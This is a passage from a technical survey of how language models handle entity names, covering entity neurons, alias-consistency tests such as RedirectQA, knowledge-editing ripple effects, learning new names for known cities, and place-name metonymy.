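| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Yes | Same, layer 2 | Both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Yes | Same, layer 2 | Troy only |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Yes | Different, layers 1 and 4 | New Mexico only |
| New York, New York City | No | Different, both layer 1 | New York City only |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | No | Different, both layer 1 | Both |

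The sharing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The first six layers contain roughly 114,000 neurons, judging by the numbering in the map. If each of the 200 entities were assigned a random neuron from these layers, we would expect about 0.2 pairs to share one, but the map has three. This suggests that some of the neurons respond to the last word of a name rather than to the entity. Yona and colleagues do not make this claim, which is an inference from their map.

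"Japan" and "Empire of Japan" are the least informative pair, because the empire was an earlier form of the same state, and a neuron for Japan as an entity might reasonably respond to both. That explanation doesn't work for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, a football club, or for Troy and Helen of Troy, a person. Helen of Troy also fails the trust check while Troy passes, possibly because the word "Troy" activates the neuron in both names but the neuron mainly gives access to facts about the city.

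The two pairs that end in different words also fit the last-word explanation. "New York City" ends in "City" and has a different neuron from "New York", although people often use the shorter name for the city. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" concern the same figure in different religious traditions, but no single neuron came first for both. These pairs would be evidence against the explanation only if they had shared a neuron.

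"Mexico" and "New Mexico" do count against it, because they end in the same word but their top neurons are three layers apart. Perhaps the model learns a separate neuron for a fixed name as common as "New Mexico" but not for a rarer one such as "Empire of Japan". Busigin and Pinter observed that other models take time to combine several words into one name, which would fit with the later layer for "New Mexico". The map has only four pairs that share a last word, too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

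Earlier work had found neurons that respond to particular words. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a token detector as a neuron that responds to between one and five tokens and rarely to anything else. A model with 66 billion parameters had 5,351 of them, and the larger models had many from the first layer onwards. A detector's tokens were usually variants of the same word that differed in capitalisation, spacing or grammatical form. A detector for "Madrid" would receive a high stability score for both the city and the club.

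The same problem affects single-word names. The map includes "Up", "Seven", "Friends" and "Suits", whose neurons all pass the trust check. A prompt such as "The budget of Seven" gives some indication that Seven is the film, but "The origin of Seven" gives much less. A neuron for the word could respond equally to both. The ambiguous "Georgia" also has a single neuron in the map. Names such as "Real Madrid", "Bank of Japan" and "Michelle Obama" would test this more directly. If Barack Obama's neuron also ranked first for Michelle Obama, "a neuron for the surname" would be a better description.

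### Washington, the White House and the missing United States

The map has no entry for the United States, so it can't show whether "America", "the US" and "USA" lead to one neuron. It does include "Washington, D.C.", which fails the trust check, and "White House", which passes with a neuron in layer 1. Among other capitals, Beijing, London, Paris and Tokyo pass, but Berlin fails. China also fails, so even a very prominent country may lack a neuron that this method can verify.

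"Washington, D.C." may fail more because of the neuron the search selected than because of what the model knows about the city. Its top neuron is in layer 0, and all sixteen entities with a top neuron in that layer fail. At that depth, the model has had only one attention step to connect "D.C." with "Washington", so the neuron may respond mainly to the abbreviation. The success of "White House" is also hard to interpret, because the neuron may not distinguish between the building, which the prompt "The location of White House" suggests, and the US presidency, which "The policy of White House" suggests.

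### One neuron or a combination of several?

A neuron that passes every test may still be only the most visible part of a wider representation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found no single neuron in an early layer of a language model that responded only to "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other combinations of tokens. Each of the three also responded to many unrelated things. The paper proposes that early layers mainly combine words in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also reports that neurons in the first feed-forward block often respond to an extreme variety of inputs.

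The search for entity cells could miss such a combination because it ranks neurons one at a time. If three neurons jointly represented "FBI", the method would report the most stable of them and ignore the other two. Testing the top five together doesn't rule this out, because the neurons that work in combination may not be the five that are most stable individually. Yona and colleagues accept that their method may overlook representations spread over several neurons. But for those 74 entities, amplifying one neuron sufficiently made the correct answer much more likely, which is difficult to explain if each neuron holds only a small and ambiguous part of the entity.

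The model doesn't have enough neurons to give each entity its own. Wikipedia has articles on millions of entities, but the layers where nearly all the entity cells appear have only about 114,000 neurons. At most, a small group of prominent entities could have dedicated neurons, and the rest would have to share. Even Obama's neuron might respond to obscure names that nobody has tested, and comparing its responses to Obama and Trump would not reveal this.

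Google DeepMind's team had found little sign of such a neuron for Michael Jordan in a different model. Yona and colleagues suggest that model families may really differ, and that the Qwen models' training data could be one reason. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in feed-forward blocks can describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This gives some support to looking for an entity in single neurons, but it doesn't imply that one neuron is enough to represent it.

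No independent team appears to have replicated the entity-cell results in published work yet. The most useful replication would include many more organisations and countries, use more than two prompts for each, and test the effect of suppression across names.

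## Does a model know the same facts under every name?

If a model's representations of two names for the same entity only partly overlap, the model may get a fact right under one name and wrong under the other. Researchers can test for this by asking the same questions under each name and comparing the answers. They can do this for thousands of names, even when the model's weights are private.

### How RedirectQA pairs names with facts

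Nishida and colleagues built RedirectQA, a dataset for this purpose, from Wikipedia's redirect pages. They began with facts in Wikidata, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Pelé, occupation, footballer). They kept 16 relations, including occupation, sport and city of birth, and sampled 500,000 facts. For each subject, they looked up the redirects to its Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's editors label many of these redirects by type, such as initialism, pseudonym, former name or misspelling, and the team used 33 of the types.

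They also dropped any redirect that matched the English label of a Wikidata entity. This keeps ambiguity out of the test, but it also removes some of the short names people use most, which often refer to several things. Results may therefore be better than they would be on everyday usage.

The finished dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. The aliases include 8,667 alternative names or abbreviations, 4,928 spelling variants and 2,884 typical errors, and some belong to more than one type.

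The team tested 13 models. Ten come from families whose training text is public: Pythia (four sizes, up to 12 billion parameters), OpenSciRef (two sizes) and OLMo 2 (four sizes, up to 32 billion). The other three are Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each question followed 15 worked examples, one from each of the other relations, to show the format without hinting at the answer. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right object, so "soccer" would count for "association football" if both names were accepted.

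### Two wrong answers also agree

Before building the full dataset, Nishida and colleagues added redirects to PopQA, the question set Yona and colleagues used in their search for entity neurons, and tested Pythia-12B on it. These are the results for 14,489 pairs.

| | Canonical name right | Canonical name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alias right | 4,285 | 608 |
| Alias wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. This figure understates the problem because the model failed under both names in nearly half of all pairs, and these pairs count as consistent even when the two wrong answers differ. Among the 7,106 pairs where the model was right under the canonical name, it was wrong under the alias in 39.7%.

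This can make a weak model look better than a strong one. Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 pairs. The weak model gets 10 right under the canonical name and 5 of those right under the alias. The strong model gets 80 right under the canonical name and 64 of those right under the alias. Both get everything else wrong. The weak model's outcome changes in only 5 pairs, so it is 95% consistent, while the strong model's changes in 16, so it is 84% consistent. Yet under the alias, the weak model misses half of what it got right under the canonical name, and the strong model misses only a fifth.

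For this reason, Nishida and colleagues report results separately for pairs where the model answered correctly under the canonical name and pairs where it did not. To interpret a single consistency score, a reader also needs to know how many of the matching answers were correct.

### Which kinds of names work best

Across the 13 models, spelling variants were the most stable, alternative names and abbreviations were the least stable, and typical errors generally fell in between. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor either of the two instruction-tuned open models was fully consistent. Rewording the questions changed accuracy but left the differences between types of name much the same.

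The size of these differences is clearest in an earlier edition of the dataset. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-12B on that edition in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, a paper in Japanese. The matching-outcomes column in the table below is calculated from their counts.

| Type of alias | Pairs | Same outcome under both names | Alias right when canonical name is right | Alias right when canonical name is wrong |
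|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 90.0% | 84.2% | 5.8% |
| Typical errors | 705 | 89.6% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 88.0% | 68.6% | 5.9% |

The model failed to recall about one in six of the facts it knew under the canonical name when given a different spelling, and almost one in three when given an alternative name or abbreviation. But the three types look almost equally consistent if wrong answers are also counted.

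Part of that gap may come from the entities rather than their names. Pythia-12B answered 42.6% of the canonical questions correctly in the group with spelling variants, but 23.6% in the group with alternative names. If the model had learned less about the second group, any change in wording might lower its accuracy. A fairer comparison would use a spelling variant and a pseudonym of the same person.

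Among abbreviations, initialisms were especially weak. In the full dataset, a form such as "NYT" often failed where "The New York Times" succeeded. In the earlier edition, Pythia-12B gave the right genre for the video game "Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate" (role-playing) but answered "action" for "NWN2:MOW". Nishida and colleagues suggest that long versions of names may have done better than initialisms because they keep words that help the model find the fact. Those words could also help it guess, as "Nights" and "Mysteries" might for this game's genre.

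A small change to a name can also change the model's answer. Pythia-12B correctly named Warren Buffett as the father of "Howard Graham Buffett", but for "Howard G. Buffett" it answered "Howard Buffett".

### When the alias succeeds and the canonical name fails

A model sometimes recalls a fact better under an alias. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but gave the correct sport, soccer, when the question called him "Pepillo II". It described the singer George Clanton as a boxer, but got his occupation right under "Mirror Kisses", a name he has used for his music. Nishida and colleagues note that Clanton appears to be better known under his own name. They conclude that a model doesn't necessarily recall a fact best under the name people know best.

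Guessing could explain some of these cases. "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, so a model that had never encountered the name might still answer "singer". Several of the relations have a few very common answers, so a model that guesses wrong under one name can easily guess right under another. The model answered correctly under the alias in only about 6% of the pairs where it had failed under the canonical name, and lucky guesses could account for a large part of so small a share. Asking the same questions about invented names would show how often guesses succeed.

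The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the main result. Some of the correct answers under canonical names may have been guesses, and in those cases a wrong answer under another name doesn't show that the model lost knowledge when the name changed.

### Asking the model whether two names match

An easier test is to ask a model directly whether two names belong to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues tried this with Pythia-12B, using questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For every true pair they made two false ones, one by changing a random character in one of the names and the other by substituting a similar entity.

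The model answered yes for 33.4% of the true pairs and no for 71.1% of the false ones. The average of the two, 52.2%, is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For spelling variants, it answered yes for only 30.5% of the true pairs, although its factual answers were most stable under these names.

A model can thus recall the same fact under two names but fail to confirm that the names refer to the same thing. Pythia-12B is not trained to follow instructions, and a newer chat model would probably do better on yes-or-no questions. Still, this discrepancy is a reason not to treat such answers as a measure of how a model represents the names.

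### Does text about one name help with another?

The failures under aliases might mean that a model learns facts separately for each name. If so, its accuracy on questions that use "NYT" should depend on how often "NYT" appears in its training text, not on how often "The New York Times" does.

Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models with public training text. They used a program to find mentions of each entity, then counted how often each name occurred and how often the entity occurred under any name. Because the two counts rise together, they used partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count correlates with accuracy after removing what the other count predicts. For aliases, the entity's total frequency correlated positively with accuracy in all ten models, with values between 0.065 and 0.151. The alias's own frequency usually correlated with accuracy too. In Pythia-12B,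 the values were 0.146 for the entity and 0.064 for the alias.

Mentions under other names therefore seem to help, which suggests that the model's access to the facts is partly shared across names. The effect is small, however, since a correlation of 0.146 accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. It could also come partly from counting errors. The program that counts mentions is less reliable for unusual names, so the entity's total could predict accuracy partly because it makes up for errors in the alias's count.

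### Changing a fact under one name

A model that answers correctly under two names may store the fact once or twice. One way to find out is to change the fact under one name and check whether the answer under the other name changes too. Researchers can do this with knowledge editing, a group of methods for replacing a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it on a large body of text.

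Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a set of tests called RippleEdits, one of which is subject aliasing. An edit changes a fact (e, r, o) into (e, r, o\*), where e is the subject, r the relation and o the object. The test then asks for the same relation under an alias e′, and expects the new object:

(e′, r, o) → (e′, r, o\*)

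In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the model must then name the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". The aliases come from Wikidata.

One of the editing methods they tested, ROME, makes it possible to see why an edit might carry over. ROME changes a weight matrix W in a feed-forward block by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For any input x to that matrix, the output changes by u(v · x). ROME sets v to match the input that the edited name produces, and u to produce the new fact. If an alias produces a similar input, v · x is large and the model outputs the new fact for the alias too. If the alias produces a very different input, v · x is close to zero and the model still outputs the old fact. For ROME, the aliasing test therefore indirectly measures whether two names have similar representations at the edited layer.

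Cohen and colleagues applied ROME and two other editing methods, MEMIT and MEND, to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on other consequences of an edit was much lower. After MEMIT edits to popular entities in GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 100% on aliases and 6.7% on facts that follow logically from the edit. For example, the model could learn that Prince had a new sibling, under both of his names, without learning that Prince was that person's sibling.

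### What the aliasing score leaves out

This looks much better than the results from RedirectQA, but the two tests measure different things. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. If LLaMA-7B could not name Prince's siblings when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", the question dropped out. On average, 87% of the test questions about popular entities remained for that model, but only 44% of those about recently added facts. (These shares cover all the tests, not just aliasing.)

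The remaining questions therefore included few aliases that the model had never connected to the entity, so the score overstates how many names lead to a fact. But these are the right questions for deciding whether a model stores a fact once or twice, because the model already gave the fact under both names. If it had a separate association for each name, editing one should usually have left the other unchanged.

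That argument requires asking the same question about unrelated people as a control. RippleEdits omits this control because older benchmarks already included it. Without it, an edit that made the model name Nicholas Carminowe as everyone's sibling would get a perfect aliasing score, even if the model had no link between "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson". The RippleEdits results show that edits can also spill over to other facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's mother is. After ROME edits to popular entities in LLaMA-7B, accuracy on such facts was only 20.6%.

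The aliases may also make the test easier. "Prince Roger Nelson" includes the word "Prince", and a shared word could make the representations of two names similar even if the model doesn't know that both names refer to one person. RippleEdits doesn't group aliases by type, so it has no separate score for pairs that share no words, such as "Jack Back" and "David Guetta".

### More recent editing results

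Subject aliasing remains a standard test. The benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) includes its own version, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses the example of Prince. *SUIT* (2025) compares scores for its own method, AlphaEdit and MEMIT on 100 edits to popular entities.

| Method | Subject's alias | Subject described through another entity | Other facts about the subject kept |
|---|---|---|---|
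| AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.597 |
| SUIT | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| MEMIT | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.220 |

After edits with AlphaEdit and SUIT, the model gave the new fact for every tested alias but for none of the descriptions. The middle column tests descriptions, for example by changing Prince's sibling and then asking for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. An alias leads to the entity more directly, whereas the model may first have to work out whom a description refers to. By the time it has done so, the hidden state may have passed the layers that the edit changed.

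MEMIT scored low on aliases in this comparison, but it scored 100% on them with GPT-2 XL in the tests by Cohen and colleagues. It also did badly on every other criterion in this comparison, including preserving other correct answers to the edited question (0.074), so the edits probably damaged the model more generally. An aliasing score can therefore reflect the quality of the edit as well as the link between the names.

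Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *SAKE* (2025) reports that its method of this kind did better than weight editing in both models tested, on every measure used with popular entities, including aliasing. This suggests that each alias doesn't need its own correction.

The number of edits used to calculate a score also matters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Only edits that passed the initial check counted towards the other scores, and between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing the results directly, because each score covers a different set of edits. A method that succeeded on 18 easy cases could have a higher aliasing score than one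 that succeeded on 99.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes a way to predict which other facts an edit will affect. For each of two facts, it computes the gradient, which describes how every weight in the model would have to change to make that fact more likely. It then measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity. The more similar they are, the more likely an edit to one fact is to affect the other, even when the facts have no logical connection. This method could identify in advance which aliases an edit will miss, and whether the edit will spread to a different entity with a similar name.

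### Teaching a model a new name

In the editing tests, both names had already appeared in the model's training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can connect a completely new name to an entity from its earlier training when no text states the connection.

Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on statements about the distance and direction from a coded city to known cities, for example, that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that the model could not just copy the name of a neighbouring town. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised. No single statement is enough to identify Paris, so a reader with a map would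 have to combine several.

The team trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different codes for the cities, on 25,225 statements, or 5,045 per city. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved would have been right 20% of the time by guessing.

The models could also use facts they had learned under the city's real name. When asked to choose a common food in the coded city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57% without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, with an average error of about 180 km on distances to far-away cities, compared with about 280 km.

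The link seems to form during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when Treutlein and colleagues instead placed up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, again without letting it write out its reasoning. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled individual distances and worked out the city only when asked.

It is harder to tell how far the code becomes an alias of Paris. Someone could answer the question about food knowing only that City 50337 was in France, without linking it to Paris. The questions about the city's identity also go only from the code to existing knowledge. A stricter test would teach the model something new about City 50337, such as the name of an invented festival, and then ask about it using "Paris". Treutlein and colleagues mention earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models that had seen a relationship in only one order failed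 to learn it in the other. A link from a new name to an old one might also fail in reverse.

Their training data was also unusually clean. Ordinary text about a pseudonym or a shell company contains a lot of irrelevant material and rarely offers thousands of similar clues. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this kind of inference where it would matter for safety, but noted that the variety of ordinary training text could also make it easier.

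Related experiments suggest that models can absorb quite different information about a new name. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin spoke German, and the model replied in German when a prompt assigned it that role. The description and the prompt used the same name, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between names. Combining the two designs would test this if the descriptions used one name for the chatbot and the prompt used another.

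### Entities that change their names

Renamed entities would provide a natural version of these experiments. Turkey asked international organisations in 2022 to call it Türkiye, Twitter became X in 2023, and the US government began calling the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" in 2025. No published study appears to have tested whether models know the same facts under these old and new names. RedirectQA contains 979 entries for former names, but Nishida and colleagues report no separate score for them.

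The frequency results suggest that a model could recall facts more reliably under an entity's old name for years after a change, because most of the text about the entity still uses that name. The effect would also differ between new names. "X" is a letter with many other uses, so a model needs context to recognise that it means the company. "Türkiye" differs from "Turkey" by only a few letters, although its tokens may be quite different. "Gulf of America" shares two words with "Gulf of Mexico", and choosing between them can express a political position.

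After an entity is renamed, new facts about it mostly appear under the new name, but many people still ask about it under the old one. RippleEdits tests the opposite case by editing a fact under an entity's main name and asking for it under the aliases. A useful study would take a model trained before the renaming, add facts that use only the new name, and ask for them under the old one.

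## What happens when an entity is named only indirectly, as in "Washington said"?

The meaning of "Washington" depends on the rest of the sentence. It is a metonym for the US government in "Washington imposed sanctions", but it refers to the city itself in "Washington opened a new metro line". By contrast, two names for one country, such as "Turkey" and "Türkiye", are normally interchangeable whatever a sentence says about it.

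Many place-name metonyms follow a few patterns. A capital can stand for a government ("Beijing objected"), a building for the institution inside it ("Downing Street declined to comment"), and a country for its team ("Germany lost in the semi-final"). *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, "Vancouver welcomes you", where the city's name refers to its people. The paper cites earlier estimates that between 13% and 20% of place names in text are metonyms.

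### Why a metonym is not an alias

An alias can replace the canonical name in almost any sentence without making it false. "The United States has fifty states" stays true if you replace "The United States" with "America", but not with "Washington". If someone asks for the capital of Washington, the right answer is Olympia, because the question must be about the state. A model that merged "Washington" with "the United States" would get such questions wrong.

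A model that kept the two completely apart would make the opposite mistake. After reading "Washington imposed sanctions on Iran", it could not identify the country that imposed them. A model therefore needs separate but linked representations of the city, the government and the country, and a way to choose the right one from context.

The sentence pattern alone doesn't determine which entity "Washington" refers to. In "Washington sued the federal government", it probably refers to the state of Washington, which has its own government. If "Washington" were always interpreted as the federal government, the sentence would mean that the federal government sued itself. A canonical name can also be indirect. In "The United States imposed sanctions", the country's name arguably stands for its government.

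### Two datasets with different rules

Researchers have mostly treated metonymy as a classification task, in which a program decides whether a marked word in a sentence is literal or metonymic. Two standard datasets cover place names. Markert and Nissim's dataset, prepared for the SemEval-2007 competition, has 1,833 sentences from a collection of British texts, and ReLocaR (2017) has 2,026 sentences from Wikipedia.

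The SemEval and ReLocaR guidelines conflict on the use of a place name for its government. In "Moscow opposed the sanctions", SemEval counts "Moscow" as literal, while ReLocaR counts it as metonymic on the grounds that a government is more like an organisation or a group of people than like a place. A program that gives the same answer for this sentence in both datasets will therefore be marked wrong in one of them.

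Experts can also disagree when they use the same list of meanings. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives the example of "the mood varies widely from country to country". Two of three experts took "country" to mean a territory. The third took it to mean a political body but accepted that the other reading was possible. The language models mostly chose "territory". When experts split like this, a model's score depends partly on whose judgement became the official answer.

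### Classifying a name without seeing it

Li and colleagues tested how much the name itself matters. They trained BERT-large to classify place names as literal or metonymic, and in one version they replaced each name with "X" in both training and testing. This was meant to stop the model from learning, for example, that "Vancouver" is always a metonym because the only "Vancouver" in its training data was one. The last row of this table is calculated from the number of literal and metonymic examples in each dataset.

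| Accuracy | SemEval-2007 (places) | ReLocaR |
|---|---|---|
| Name visible | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Name replaced by "X" | 88.2% | 94.4% |
| Name replaced, trained on the other dataset | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Always choosing the more common label | 79.5% | 50.9% |

Hiding the name improved accuracy on both datasets. The SemEval score is less impressive than it looks because about four in five place names in that dataset are literal. A model trained on ReLocaR did worse on the SemEval data than a program that always answered "literal" would. Li and colleagues suggest that the training transferred poorly because the datasets differ in their guidelines and their shares of metonyms.

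The masking result also limits what we can conclude about entities from these scores. A model that sees only "X imposed sanctions" can infer that X is probably a government, but not whether it is American or Russian. High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require a link between "Washington" and the United States. The SemEval data includes finer labels, such as place-for-people and place-for-event, but these identify the pattern, not the particular people or event.

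Masking also points to a problem for studies of hidden states. BERT processes a sentence in both directions, so its representation of "Washington" can draw on the later word "imposed", but a left-to-right model's can't. If "Washington" is the first word, its hidden state in such a model is identical in "Washington imposed sanctions" and "Washington opened a new metro line". The model can only distinguish the government from the city at a later token, so a researcher who measures at the last token of the name will miss the distinction.

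Li and colleagues sorted 150 of their classifier's errors by hand. The largest group, 44%, involved misleading wording or complex meaning. For instance, "America" is literal in "America's nuclear stockpile", but "Lebanon" is metonymic in "Lebanon's long ordeal". Avoiding another 23% required knowledge of the world, as in "Sex, drugs and Vietnam have haunted Bill Clinton's campaign", where "Vietnam" means the war and Clinton's actions during it. In 12%, the clue was in a neighbouring sentence that the model did not receive, and in 8% the sentence structure was too complex.

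In a further 8% of errors, both readings fit. "Malaysia" in "aid from Malaysia to Kosovo" could be the place the aid came from or the government that sent it. The last 5% came from the labels, some of which Li and colleagues thought were wrong. Newer models contain far more information about Vietnam and Bill Clinton than BERT did, so they should make fewer errors from missing knowledge, but they can't avoid the errors that come from having to choose between two acceptable readings.

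### How well newer models recognise metonyms

*ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) tested models that had not been specifically trained for the task. Its dataset of 6,000 Wikipedia sentences focuses on common nouns, such as "stadium" in "the stadium erupted". Two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for nouns that name a place.

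GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were prompted to put the noun in a category, such as container or location, and then reason through questions designed for that category. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 66.7 out of 100 on the metonymic sentences. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "metonymic" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of metonyms that it finds. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.3, or 68.3 with a majority vote over nine answers. A small BERT model trained on the dataset scored higher than both, at 75.2.

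Ghosh and Jiang also ran Llama-3.1-70B on the older place-name datasets. It scored 86.1 on ReLocaR's metonyms but only 50.0 on SemEval's. Different annotation guidelines may explain part of this gap, because labeling "Moscow" metonymic in "Moscow opposed the sanctions" counts as correct in ReLocaR but as an error in SemEval. False positives also lower the score more on the SemEval test, where only 167 of 888 examples are metonyms.

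Scores were higher in *MetFuse* (2026), also by Ghosh and Jiang. They took literal sentences about people and used Llama-3.1-8B to generate related places, institutions or objects that could replace the person. For "The Queen officially pronounced Turing pardoned", it generated "crown", "monarchy" and "Buckingham Palace", and BERT ranked "Buckingham Palace" as the most likely to fit. Human annotators checked the results, and the dataset contains 1,000 sets of sentences.

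Four newer models then classified the noun as metonymic or not. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored an F1 of 93.9, Llama-3.1-70B 90.4, Qwen3-30B 85.4 and GPT-OSS-20B 67.3. GPT-OSS-20B was rarely wrong when it classified a noun as metonymic, but it missed nearly half of the metonyms. All four models found slightly more metonyms when the sentence also had a metaphorical verb, as in "The newsroom butchered you in that interview". Ghosh and Jiang suggest that such a verb requires a living subject, which makes it harder to read "newsroom" as a room.

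These scores probably overstate how well the models distinguish literal and metonymic uses of a name. The metonymic examples used a place name such as "Buckingham Palace", while the literal ones kept the original noun, "the Queen". A model could do well by calling every place metonymic and every person literal, because the test had no sentence like "Tourists photographed Buckingham Palace", in which the same name refers to the building.

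### Did Australia the country beat Canada?

Recognising a metonym when asked about it may be easier for a language model than interpreting one correctly unprompted. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024), Saba gave a model short texts and asked what they said. From a text about a football match, the model concluded that Australia the country, rather than its national team, had beaten Canada. In another text, "Barcelona" referred at once to a city that someone had visited, a team that had beaten Real Madrid and the citizens who would be voting on independence. According to Saba, the model took all three to be the city.

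Saba worries that a program using these answers to build a database could give the item for Australia both a land area and a goalkeeper. The examples are weak evidence about how often models fail, because Saba presents single answers and doesn't identify the model. It is also unclear how serious some of the errors are, because people write "Australia beat Canada" without confusing a team with a continent, and a model may do the same. Asking the model how many players the winner had on the field would show whether it had misunderstood.

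No published study appears to have repeated Saba's tests on current models, so it is unclear whether they would still fail. The *MetFuse* results suggest that several models from 2024 and 2025 would recognise the metonym if asked specifically about the word "Australia", a hint that Saba's model did not have.

Saba also gives a reason not to merge two expressions even when they refer to the same thing. If Mary told her friends something about Madrid, it doesn't follow that she told them something about "the capital of Spain", since she may not know that Madrid is the capital. John can enjoy films about Billy the Kid without knowing the name William H. Bonney. To follow such sentences, a model has to represent that both names refer to the same thing and track which name the person in the sentence knows.

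Saba claims that neural networks can't do this because they treat expressions with the same referent as interchangeable. The RedirectQA results in the previous section make the strong form of that claim hard to accept, since Pythia-12B often gave different answers about the same entity under different names. Models do retain differences between names, but these results don't show whether they use those differences correctly when reasoning about what Mary knows.

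### Looking for the two senses in hidden states

None of this shows what happens inside a model when it reads "the Kremlin" or "Downing Street". No published study appears to have probed the hidden states of current models for the literal and metonymic senses of such names, perhaps partly because metonymy gets little attention in general. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (Kühn, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2024) found that work on detecting figures of speech concentrates on a few popular ones, such as metaphor, irony and sarcasm.

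Evidence about ambiguous names helps only a little with this question. The models that Sakata and colleagues tested could distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the US state, but those two places only share a name. With "Washington", the model should distinguish the city from the government and also preserve the connection between them.

The closest internal measurement comes from *MetFuse*, in which Ghosh and Jiang compared a model's vector for the original noun, such as "Queen", with its vector for the metonym in the matching sentence, such as "Buckingham Palace". The average cosine similarity (at most 1) was 0.58 in Llama-3.1-70B, 0.71 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.91 in Qwen3-30B. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison to unrelated nouns, which might score almost as high in the same position because the rest of the sentence is nearly the same. In some models, nearly all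 pairs of words also have high similarity.

Work on metaphor offers better methods. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models to label paired sentences, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", as literal or metaphorical. They copied hidden states from one sentence into the other, one token and layer at a time, to see which ones changed the label. As expected, the word that differed and the last token before the answer affected the label. So did the full stop and the token just before it, which suggests that the models collect information about the sentence's meaning there.

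They then searched for a small set of directions that control the label. If the columns of a matrix R are these directions, h is the hidden state and μ is the average hidden state for sentences of the other kind, the intervention is

h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀμ

The second term removes the part of h along the chosen directions, and the third adds the corresponding part of μ. With 16 directions, this kind of intervention reversed the label for about 79% of test examples in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. The same method could look for directions that distinguish a place from its government. Success would show that the model represents the distinction in a usable form, but not that it links each place to the correct government.

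### "The capital of the state containing Dallas"

The internal evidence is stronger for descriptions, another kind of indirect reference. The description "the state containing Dallas" identifies Texas by stating its relation to Dallas, while the reader of a metonym has to supply the relation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also have learned a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" without representing Texas.

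To find out, they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. They labelled each feature from the texts that activated it and grouped features with related meanings. They then graphed how the groups influenced one another. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, although the prompt never mentions Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, led to the answer "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

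A transcoder only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the account by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital were largely unchanged, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features mostly intact.

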